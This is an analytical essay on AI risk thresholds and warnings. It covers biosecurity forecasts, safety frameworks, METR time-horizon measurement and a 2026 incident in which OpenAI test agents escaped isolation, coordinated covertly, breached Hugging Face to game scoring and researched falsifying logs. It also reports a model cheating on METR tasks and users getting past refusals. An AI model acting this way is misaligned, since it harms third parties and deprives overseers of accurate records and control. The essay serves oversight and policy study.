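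The first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that the median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. With strong protections on AI models and mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent. If the epidemic killed 100,000 people, that reduction of 0.85 percentage points would save roughly 850 lives a year on average. Even if there were only a 5 percent chance (an invented figure) that AI had such an effect, the precautions would save about 42 lives a year on average, and many more if the epidemic was larger. However, chatbots would also refuse some scientists' legitimate questions.

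The companies could provide only part of this benefit, because the experts assumed both that every frontier model had closed weights and good safeguards and that governments of major economies enforced the DNA checks. The safeguards of the time were also weak. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90 percent of the people with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past them.

The opposing case is that the announcements told the public very little. "We cannot rule it out" reflects the quality of the tests as much as the ability of the model. A company could say it truthfully whether it thought the chance that its model had crossed the line was 5 percent or 95 percent. It will also stay true of every later, more capable model until someone invents a better test. An official who heard it in May and again in July could not tell whether the danger had grown. When the trial then led forecasters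 to lower their estimates slightly, an on-or-off label could not reflect the change.

Both cases seem right, because the threshold served two purposes. It should trigger precautions early, since they are a small burden compared with the possible loss. But as a warning to everyone else, it needs to give some indication of how likely the danger is. A company could do both by taking the precautions and publishing its probability that the model has crossed the threshold, along with the result that would change that estimate. Parry and colleagues' forecasters did this for hypothetical trials, so it's clearly possible.

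Anthropic was more definite in September 2026, when it reported that its biological threshold for help with known weapons had been reached, but that the next one, for help with novel weapons, had not. The first finding seems at odds with the forecasters' median of 7 percent for a 2026 repeat of the trial, which would mean almost no uplift. The two don't strictly contradict each other, because the threshold and the trial cover different tasks and people. But if AI now gives significant help to people with basic training, a new trial should find a clear effect, and if it doesn't, Anthropic's finding will look doubtful. The second finding is harder to check, because a model that helps design novel weapons would mostly help experts, and nobody has yet run a laboratory trial with experts.

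### Who the misuse came from

Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* reports that Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users broke its rules with work that could support biological weapons. The users were all researchers outside the United States, and Anthropic closed their accounts. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase* reports that some had found ways around the model's restrictions after it refused their first requests. The researchers' intentions are unclear, since legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics.

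Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity specialist at King's College London, told reporters that AI in such cases amplifies existing expertise and doesn't remove the need for it. The forecasters, the trial and the companies' first thresholds all focused on beginners, who, if she is right, need the most help to become dangerous. There are far more beginners, and they are easier to recruit for a study, but a trained researcher needs much less help.

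Controls on materials have the advantage of applying to experts and beginners alike, whichever AI model they use. By November 2026 the United States had imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* report listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the lab's two purposes is to keep AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The public money alone would pay for dozens of repeats of Active Site's trial.

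## AI cyber capability and the warnings of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of the test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI had a published policy for dealing with dangerous cyber abilities, and some of its staff had seen signs of trouble since late May, but Hugging Face had to discover the break-in for itself.

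Warning about AI hacking should be easier than warning about AI-assisted biological weapons, because evaluators can have a model attempt a hack on a test machine. For biological weapons, they have to guess from the model's answers to exam questions what a beginner could do in a laboratory with its help.

### Thresholds and alert levels

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for handling severe risks. It defines capability thresholds, describes the tests the developer will run as its models improve, and lists the precautions that should be ready by the time a model reaches a threshold. Precautions can take months to build, so Google DeepMind also sets a lower alert threshold. A model that reaches the alert threshold is not yet dangerous in the company's view, but a successor soon might be.

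Google reported such an alert in 2025, saying that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google's critical capability level for cyberattacks is roughly the point at which a model could cut the cost of a high-impact attack to a tenth or less. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) quotes the model's documentation, in which Google said it was possible that a revision would reach that level "in the next few months" and that it had sped up its work on precautions.

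This warning was better than most in the earlier cases. Google gave it publicly, before the threshold was reached, and with a rough lead time, although "possible" does not specify the probability. Newman and colleagues object that Google alone chose the threshold, ran the tests and judged the results. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set thresholds, as independent bodies do for food and medicines.

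The faster models improve, the further below the threshold the alert should be. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of the cyber tasks these models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and later cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded the faster trend.

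Suppose a company sets its threshold at tasks that take an expert 40 hours, tests its models every three months and needs six months to prepare safeguards (all invented figures). A model might pass the alert level the day after a test, so the company needs nine months between the alert and the threshold. If the task length doubles every T months, the alert belongs at

40 / 2^(9/T) hours,

which is about 18 hours for a doubling time of 8 months and 11 hours for 4.7 months. A company that chose 18 hours and then met the faster trend would have only 5.3 months between the two levels. If it had to wait three months for its next test, it would have 2.3 months left for six months of work. Setting the alert lower avoids this, at the price of more false alarms.

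### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most companies could improve a lot without waiting for better science.

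Every company scored below 25 percent on stating how much risk it would accept. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" that had no measurable definition. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, and left it unclear who would decide. Someone who learns that a model has passed a threshold therefore can't tell from the framework what the company will do next.

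The grading involved judgement, and the criteria came from a proposal that SaferAI, the organisation behind the study, had helped to write. Stelling and colleagues graded only the companies' documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a more basic objection to five frameworks, four from early 2025 and OpenAI's from 2023. A test shows the minimum a model can do, because better prompting or further training may bring out more. They argue that companies treat the result as the maximum. They want each company to estimate the chance that it will fail to anticipate, detect or control a dangerous ability.

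These chances add up quickly. Suppose a company has anticipated 90 percent of the dangerous abilities that will appear, its tests detect 80 percent of those, and its safeguards work against 90 percent of the ones detected (invented figures again). The share it handles successfully is

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.65,

so it misses or mishandles about a third. Collman and colleagues also believe that disaster is the most likely result if anyone builds a superintelligent AI. Their argument about missed dangers doesn't depend on that belief, and companies could answer much of it by publishing rough ranges.

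They also noticed that Anthropic's framework had standards for releasing and securing models, but none for training them. A problem did later arise during training, though at OpenAI.

In its March 2025 framework, Anthropic still promised to pause development if a model needed safeguards it could not yet provide. Collman and colleagues point out that the company had already removed an earlier promise to plan its finances for such a pause. In February 2026 it also dropped the unconditional pledge to pause. A serious argument for dropping it is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But if every company makes its precautions depend on what the others do, they can all pass a threshold without stopping. Stelling and colleagues had raised this concern about several frameworks that measured a model's risk relative to competitors' models.

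### From "High" to "Critical"

The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for cyber ability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating entire attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

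OpenAI first applied the "High" rating in February 2026. On 7 August it said it could not rule out "Critical" for Astra, a model it had not yet released, and 25 days later, on 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached that threshold. Anthropic took more than a year to move from its first statement of this kind about biological weapons to a definite one. A company that has to say "cannot rule out" can at least try to replace it quickly with a clearer statement.

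However, the August statement came nearly four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, written the week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, reports that AI safety experts already saw it as a sign of "critical" ability. OpenAI's technical report says the agents found new vulnerabilities and could "successfully attack hardened production environments". The attack doesn't clearly meet the first part of the definition, because one company's servers are not "many" critical systems, but it comes close to meeting the second part.

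The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. AI companies usually publish their ratings when they release a model, so the public might never have seen a rating for this prototype. The ratings also covered only what a model could do if someone asked, and nobody had asked these agents to attack Hugging Face.

### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to contain them. The agents were supposed to have no contact with the internet or with one another.

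*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised on an internal OpenAI server. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together on ways to get a passing score anyway. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automatic scoring worked.

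They were trying to get around a check they had read about, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

OpenAI's two accounts give this sequence of signs and responses:

| Date | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who handled the July response |
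| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the internal server | OpenAI took the server offline and fixed the known flaws; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not notice |
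| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in by an unknown attacker | The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was safe |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and told the public a day later |

The signs in late May came more than six weeks before the break-in, the June alert two weeks before, and the July outage six days before. Any of these would have left enough time, because the necessary response was to stop a test, which is much quicker than the seven years needed to migrate to new encryption.

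The June alert is the most troubling of the three. The responders had found the message board and connected it to the test, yet eight days later the leaders dealing with the outage did not know about the board or why it mattered. The timeline in OpenAI's shorter public account omits this alert, which only the technical report describes.

The on-call staff have a reasonable defence, because a hacking test sets off security tools even when nothing is wrong, and people who deal with many harmless alerts learn to let tests continue. OpenAI doesn't say how many such alerts there were, so outsiders can't judge how unusual this one looked. But the responders also knew that agents meant to work alone were communicating, which is harder to mistake for normal testing. The defence is weaker still for 5 July, because the agents' attack on an internal server had already succeeded by then.

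Under the cost-and-loss rule, even a small chance of a break-in at another company justified a short pause to investigate. The staff seem to have asked for proof that the test was dangerous, when some doubt about its safety was reason enough to pause.

Measuring a model's full ability meant removing safeguards, so the test meant to give warning was itself dangerous. Fermi's team had also measured something dangerous by building it, but they had agreed beforehand on the layer at which to stop for the night. OpenAI's staff had no comparable rule for when to stop the test.

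### The monitors that were not running

OpenAI could probably have caught the agents by having a second model read their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before they act, and flag anything suspicious. In July, OpenAI was using such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests.

OpenAI says the system it was running in August would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is believable because the agents wrote openly about their plans, and some described the attack as unauthorised. But OpenAI checked a later version of the system against an incident it had already studied closely. It doesn't say how many false alarms the system would have caused, and no one outside the company tested the claim.

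An alarm's usefulness also depends on how the person who receives it responds. A page on 10 July would have given about a day of warning, far less than the two weeks that followed the June alert, and staff might have responded to it the same way. OpenAI's new rule for severe alerts is therefore at least as important as the monitor. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, which is right when pausing causes little disruption.

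OpenAI's records also contained warning signs that developed more slowly. Researchers who reviewed one of the training runs behind the main model found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, but the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to share, had risen sharply. Someone plotting only the overall rate would have missed this rise. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also rose during training, partly because they sometimes earned the model a reward, which made it more likely to try again.

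The test's unsolved tasks were another clue. ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Before July, OpenAI could have listed the unsolved tasks and either watched the agents working on them more closely or left those tasks out.

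Monitors of this kind work only while a model's records are accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their actions to deceive the automatic scorer. About 7 percent of the transcripts they examined contained small-scale falsified output. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors rely on. In an essay on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". That forecast seems too pessimistic, given that a monitor caught another incident in September. But if a later model keeps its plans out of its written reasoning, a similar attack would leave much less evidence.

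### Who told whom

On 6 July, OpenAI told JFrog, which makes the compromised server software, about a flaw in it. OpenAI did not warn Hugging Face, because it didn't know its agents were about to attack. From 16 to 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each had part of the explanation. Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, and OpenAI had the agents' messages. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask questions as a possible victim.

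Only the agents knew about the attack while it was happening. Some wrote that it was unethical and stayed out, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. MINT Research, in a digest of the investigation, reports that only three to six agents considered telling a human and that none did. One wrote that there was no user to notify. He Jiankui's confidants had also objected in private and found no obvious office to call. Greenblatt has since opened an address that AI agents can write to. It might help in future, but a company that wants to hear from its agents would do better to give them a direct way to reach its staff.

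Hugging Face, the company losing data, needed the information most but got none until the attack was over. OpenAI is still the main source for outsiders. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues say their scope formally began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the signs in May, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned fixes. So the independent report is good evidence of what the agents did, but it can't establish why staff failed to act on the warnings.

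The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so their counts are approximate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators say they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. To their credit, they also disclose that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their wording. A body with a legal right of entry would not have this worry because it would not depend on invitations.

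OpenAI then began reviewing its models' other activity. By late October it had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Some of these incidents were months old. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* describes one from the summer, disclosed in September, in which agents found digital keys to data at the US Department of Education but collected only public information. Transluce, a company that evaluates AI models, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to break into one of the department's websites. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

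Australia also received late notice of an incident involving its Medicare portal. A late notice can still help an organisation check its systems and change its passwords, but it gives no lead time. The delay also leaves the organisation exposed if the agents found a flaw that someone else could use.

### Pauses in training

After the July attack, OpenAI stopped all work with the prototype and locked away its weights. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, for its latest models intended for release. Heath (2026) reported this, along with a shift of resources to safety, in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* on 18 August. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August.

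A second pause followed in September, when a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted until 1 October, so it began on 20 September. Teknisk Ukeblad instead linked it to the agents' behaviour on government websites, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before announcing the pause. Both may have contributed. OpenAI said it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

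This time a monitor caught the model, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In July, eight days had passed between the break-in at Hugging Face and the alert that led OpenAI to its agents. The company had clearly fixed something, though the evidence is limited to one success, reported by OpenAI itself.

The Insider also describes Control Room, a central system that OpenAI built to stop its models. Each research task needs the system's permission to keep producing output, and it stops within 35 seconds once someone withdraws that permission. Frontier research tasks also stop if Control Room itself fails, so a failure causes a false alarm, which is much safer here than a missed one. With a stop this fast, even a few minutes of warning could be enough, provided that someone or something decides to trigger it.

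Before training resumed, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of the new environment. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, reports that the agents found new ways to reach the internet and to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. The company fixed the flaws and says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a difficult route that a capable agent might manage.

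The day before, METR and Redwood reported that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes. Training had been running again for three weeks before the public learned of it, and OpenAI alone had decided that it was safe.

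OpenAI has also been widening access to Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports an agreement in December to offer Astra models through a coding tool owned by SpaceX, with stronger protections on how people may use them. The "Critical" rating has made access depend on safeguards, as the framework intends, but outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's judgement that the safeguards work.

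Anthropic then delayed training, though no incident had prompted it to. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted the model to meet a higher standard of safety than it could yet achieve. Dozens of engineers had stopped improving the models' abilities and moved to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were joining them.

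This is closer to how a threshold should work than either of OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic stopped before anything went wrong. It did so nine months after dropping its unconditional pledge, which shows that a company can still pause without one. The delay is partial, since smaller experiments are continuing. Amodei says Anthropic will extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. If Anthropic published a list of what would satisfy him, others could check the decision.

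## AI that automates AI research

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and help train the next models. The dangerous threshold is the point at which AI does enough of its own development to speed up progress sharply. Crossing it would shorten the lead time for every other threshold. In the earlier example, a company needs nine months between an alert and a dangerous cyber ability. If progress became twice as fast, it would have only four and a half.

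Nobody has set a value for this threshold like the one physicists had for Fermi's pile. Some people doubt that any sign before the event would persuade others to act.

### Fire alarms and canaries

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Five of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when they began to cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when they were with two actors who pretended not to care. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) uses the experiment to explain what a fire alarm is for. Smoke under a door is stronger evidence of fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But an alarm lets people leave the building without looking foolish, because everyone knows that everyone else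 has heard it.

Yudkowsky predicted that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people, would arrive without a clear alarm. There would be signs that it was near, but people would always be able to dispute them. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned something about progress in AI, but also that chess takes less general intelligence than many had thought. People can interpret every later success in the same two ways.

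He also distrusted experts who said AGI was far away. At one conference he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing that AI certainly could not do within two years. After a silence, two people answered. One said no method would score 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, sentences where the reader has to work out what a word such as "it" refers to. The best score was then between 50 and 60 percent, and within months a paper reported up to 70 percent.

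Yudkowsky found another reason for doubt in a survey of 352 AI researchers. Some were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of this within 121 years. Others were asked the same about every *task* and said 44 years. Yudkowsky thinks the respondents had no real model of progress. A reader's comment under the essay suggests a different cause: people asked about occupations had already estimated dates for a series of specific jobs, and may have put the date for all occupations much later to be consistent. Under either explanation, an estimate that changes by 77 years depending on how the question is asked is no use as a warning.

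The essay's historical examples are weaker. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 percent, which Yudkowsky cites as proof that even the leading expert couldn't see one coming three years ahead. But by late 1942 Fermi's measurements showed how close it was, although the public learned of the work only after Hiroshima. So insiders may be able to measure how close a threshold is while outsiders see no sign of it, and Yudkowsky accepts this point.

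His prediction that experts would keep disagreeing has held up well. He was less accurate about embarrassment, because by the end of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had delayed training and said so publicly, although OpenAI did so only after its agents had attacked another company.

The AI researcher Oren Etzioni was more hopeful in 2020. Miners used to carry canaries because the birds collapsed before the gas harmed people, and he proposed four equivalents for human-level AI:

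- AI that formulates its own learning problems, instead of relying on people to set them up
- self-driving cars that drive as well as people
- an AI doctor that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues
- an assistant that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni thought that once one of his warning signs, or "canaries," appeared, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, which reprints his article and disputes it line by line, argues that these signs would come too late. An AI that could do a doctor's whole job, for example, would already be close to human level, and preparing for human-level AI might take many years. The response compares his plan to waiting for a local outbreak before funding a public health agency.

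Etzioni also dismissed early preparation as a version of Pascal's wager, in which an infinite loss justifies acting on any probability, however small. According to the response, human-level AI arriving soon is much more likely than a house fire, which people insure against. The response is right under the cost-and-loss rule, provided that early work would reduce the loss.

The conversation canary has clearly fallen. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, anyone with an internet connection has been able to discuss a rich topic with a machine. According to a comment on the response, GPT-2, a 2019 model, had already raised the best language-model score on Winograd schemas from 63 to 71 percent, compared with about 92 percent for people. The driving canary has partly fallen, because Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only within areas the company has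 chosen. AI systems can now take a patient's history and suggest a diagnosis, but none does a doctor's whole job.

The learning-problem canary is the hardest to judge and matters most here. AI agents now choose and run some machine-learning experiments themselves. An AI that did this reliably would be doing much of an AI researcher's work, so the warning would come at about the same time as the threshold was crossed.

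The conversation canary has so far given at least four years of lead time, though the critics feared it would give less. But Etzioni was too optimistic about how people would use that time. OpenAI, for example, built its central system for stopping models only in 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face.

### Choosing canaries with a map

Etzioni picked his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a method for finding them.

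The first step is to ask experts to identify milestones on the way to a major event. Few people are experts on the future, so Cremer and Whittlestone advise asking experts about things they work with every day. A machine-learning researcher can say what current methods do badly, and a psychologist can say which human abilities machines lack. Each limitation then becomes a milestone, reached when AI overcomes it.

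In the second step, the experts map how the milestones depend on each other. An arrow from A to B means progress on A allows progress on B. The group argues about each arrow and votes if it can't agree. Finally, the group looks for milestones with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that block the only path to something important. These are the canaries, because reaching one of them makes many other advances possible.

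In *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone illustrated the method with a map of the route to high-level machine intelligence, which they define as AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically useful work. They drew the milestones from interviews with 25 experts, 14 in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as neuroscience, psychology and philosophy. One opening question was what the experts believed deep learning, the method behind today's AI, would never be able to do.

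The map produced three candidates for canaries:

- **Variable binding**, the ability to attach symbols to what a model has learned and reuse them, which would support grammar, mathematical reasoning and the forming of concepts
- **Flexible memory**, which would let a model keep learning and revise old interpretations when it meets new information
- **Positing unobservables**, the ability to reason about things that aren't visible in a scene, such as another person's intentions

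The experts supplied the milestones, but Cremer and Whittlestone drew the arrows themselves and call the result illustrative. The experts also used different names for what may be the same problem. The arrows have no dates, so the map can't show how much time would pass between a canary and the event. Cremer and Whittlestone admit that one breakthrough might lead to the next very quickly. A good map could also help researchers reach the event sooner.

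Language models now write grammatical prose and solve hard mathematical problems. The map shows both abilities as depending on variable binding, but researchers still disagree about whether the models do it. Either the models acquired variable binding without anyone noticing, or the map was wrong about this dependence. A canary has to be something people can recognise when it happens, which favours measures based on completed tasks.

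### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, with length measured by how long they take skilled humans.

METR pays professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task several times. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the equation, which can be written as

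p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and h is the 50 percent horizon, the value of t at which p is 1/2. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1 (invented figures), the model succeeds at 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. The curve depends on the ratio of t to h, so going from one hour to two cuts the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten to twenty.

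The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. It is often misread as how long an AI can work alone, which one of the method's main developers corrects in a note for METR (2026). AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the human times are for someone new to a project, such as a freelance contractor, and that the tasks are tidier than most real work because a computer can score them. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that AI can do any two hours of an experienced engineer's work.

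### Extrapolating from 60 minutes

The 2025 paper found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If a horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every D months, then after m months it is

H₀ × 2^(m/D).

If a 60-minute horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches 60 × 2^(12/7), or about 197 minutes, after a year. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 60 × 2³ = 480 minutes, more than twice as long. Forecasts of when AI will automate research are sensitive to the doubling time they assume.

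Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), so the two forecasts can be compared with later models:

| Release | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 60 min | 60 min | 60 min (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| November 2025 | 146 min | 285 min | 320 min (Claude Opus 4.5) |
| February 2026 | 197 min | 480 min | 719 min (Claude Opus 4.6) |

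The first two estimates date from January 2026. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves slightly too shallow. For the strongest models, a shallower curve falls to 50 percent at a longer task length, so the mistake had inflated their horizons. The correction lowered recent results by up to 20 percent, which would put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 256 minutes or more. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 already includes the correction.

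Going from 60 to 719 minutes in a year means doubling in a little under three and a half months. But METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, so the true figure for Claude Opus 4.6 could be from about 6 to 24 hours. Even 6 hours is far above the 197 minutes that the old trend predicts. The results are good evidence that growth sped up, but they are too imprecise to show whether the doubling time is four months or shorter.

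Small choices also change the result a lot. Five machine-learning tasks in the suite are public, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on most of them than its predecessor. Excluding these tasks lowers its horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on them. The model also failed a few very short tasks. Passing every task under 15 minutes would have lowered its horizon from 12 hours to 9, because the curve would have been steeper.

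*How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's data held only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range the leading models were in during 2025. The topics were also public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar work, perhaps without meaning to. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human sample is small and biased. These are good reasons to distrust any single value but weaker reasons to doubt the trend, because twelvefold growth in the horizon in a year is hard to explain by noise of a factor of two.

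### The ceiling

In November 2025, METR could still use the horizon to judge a new model. It estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which was on trend, and considered the model a low-risk improvement on earlier ones. Three months later, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do most of them.

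A model's horizon is hard to measure unless the model fails a fair number of tasks. METR had about 230 tasks. Only 31 of them take people eight hours or more, and none takes more than 30. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. METR found that one in five such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its public chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding as "at least" 16 hours. By mid-August, METR had not added any later models.

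In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three different answers. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The horizon depends on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50 percent horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
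| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At one doubling every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. METR did not call any of the three figures a robust measurement.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend. The conclusion may well be right, but a judgement based on the trend is least reliable when progress suddenly speeds up. OpenAI also had to approve the post. METR says this changed none of its conclusions, but warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

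METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated openly, since OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If later models seem to misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, because the models might have learned to hide their misbehavior rather than become less dangerous.

If the horizon doubles every four months, making the longest tasks four times as long delays reaching the ceiling by only eight months. A 120-hour task takes a professional three working weeks, and METR needs several people to attempt each task because some of them will fail.

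### Measuring from inside a company

Even a perfectly measured time horizon wouldn't show how much AI speeds up AI research, and Anthropic makes the same point about public tests in general. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce the results of published papers, AI systems' success rate rose from roughly 20 percent in 2024 to nearly 100 percent fifteen months later. But a model that can reproduce a paper doesn't necessarily save its users any time, and only the companies can see whether it does.

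The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. This illustrates Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a job that aren't sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. Suppose coding takes 40 percent of a research project's time (an invented figure) and AI makes it ten times faster. The project then takes 60 + 4 = 64 percent of its former time, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Instant coding would raise this only to about 1.7.

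In September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of the resulting speedup. If this work used to take 26 percent of the total time and now took none, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Doubling the speed this way would require a share of 50 percent.

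The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead and may run experiments that nobody would have had time for, or smaller, if Claude mostly leads less important work. A rise of this size in six months would justify preparing for the threshold even if the true figure were only half as high.

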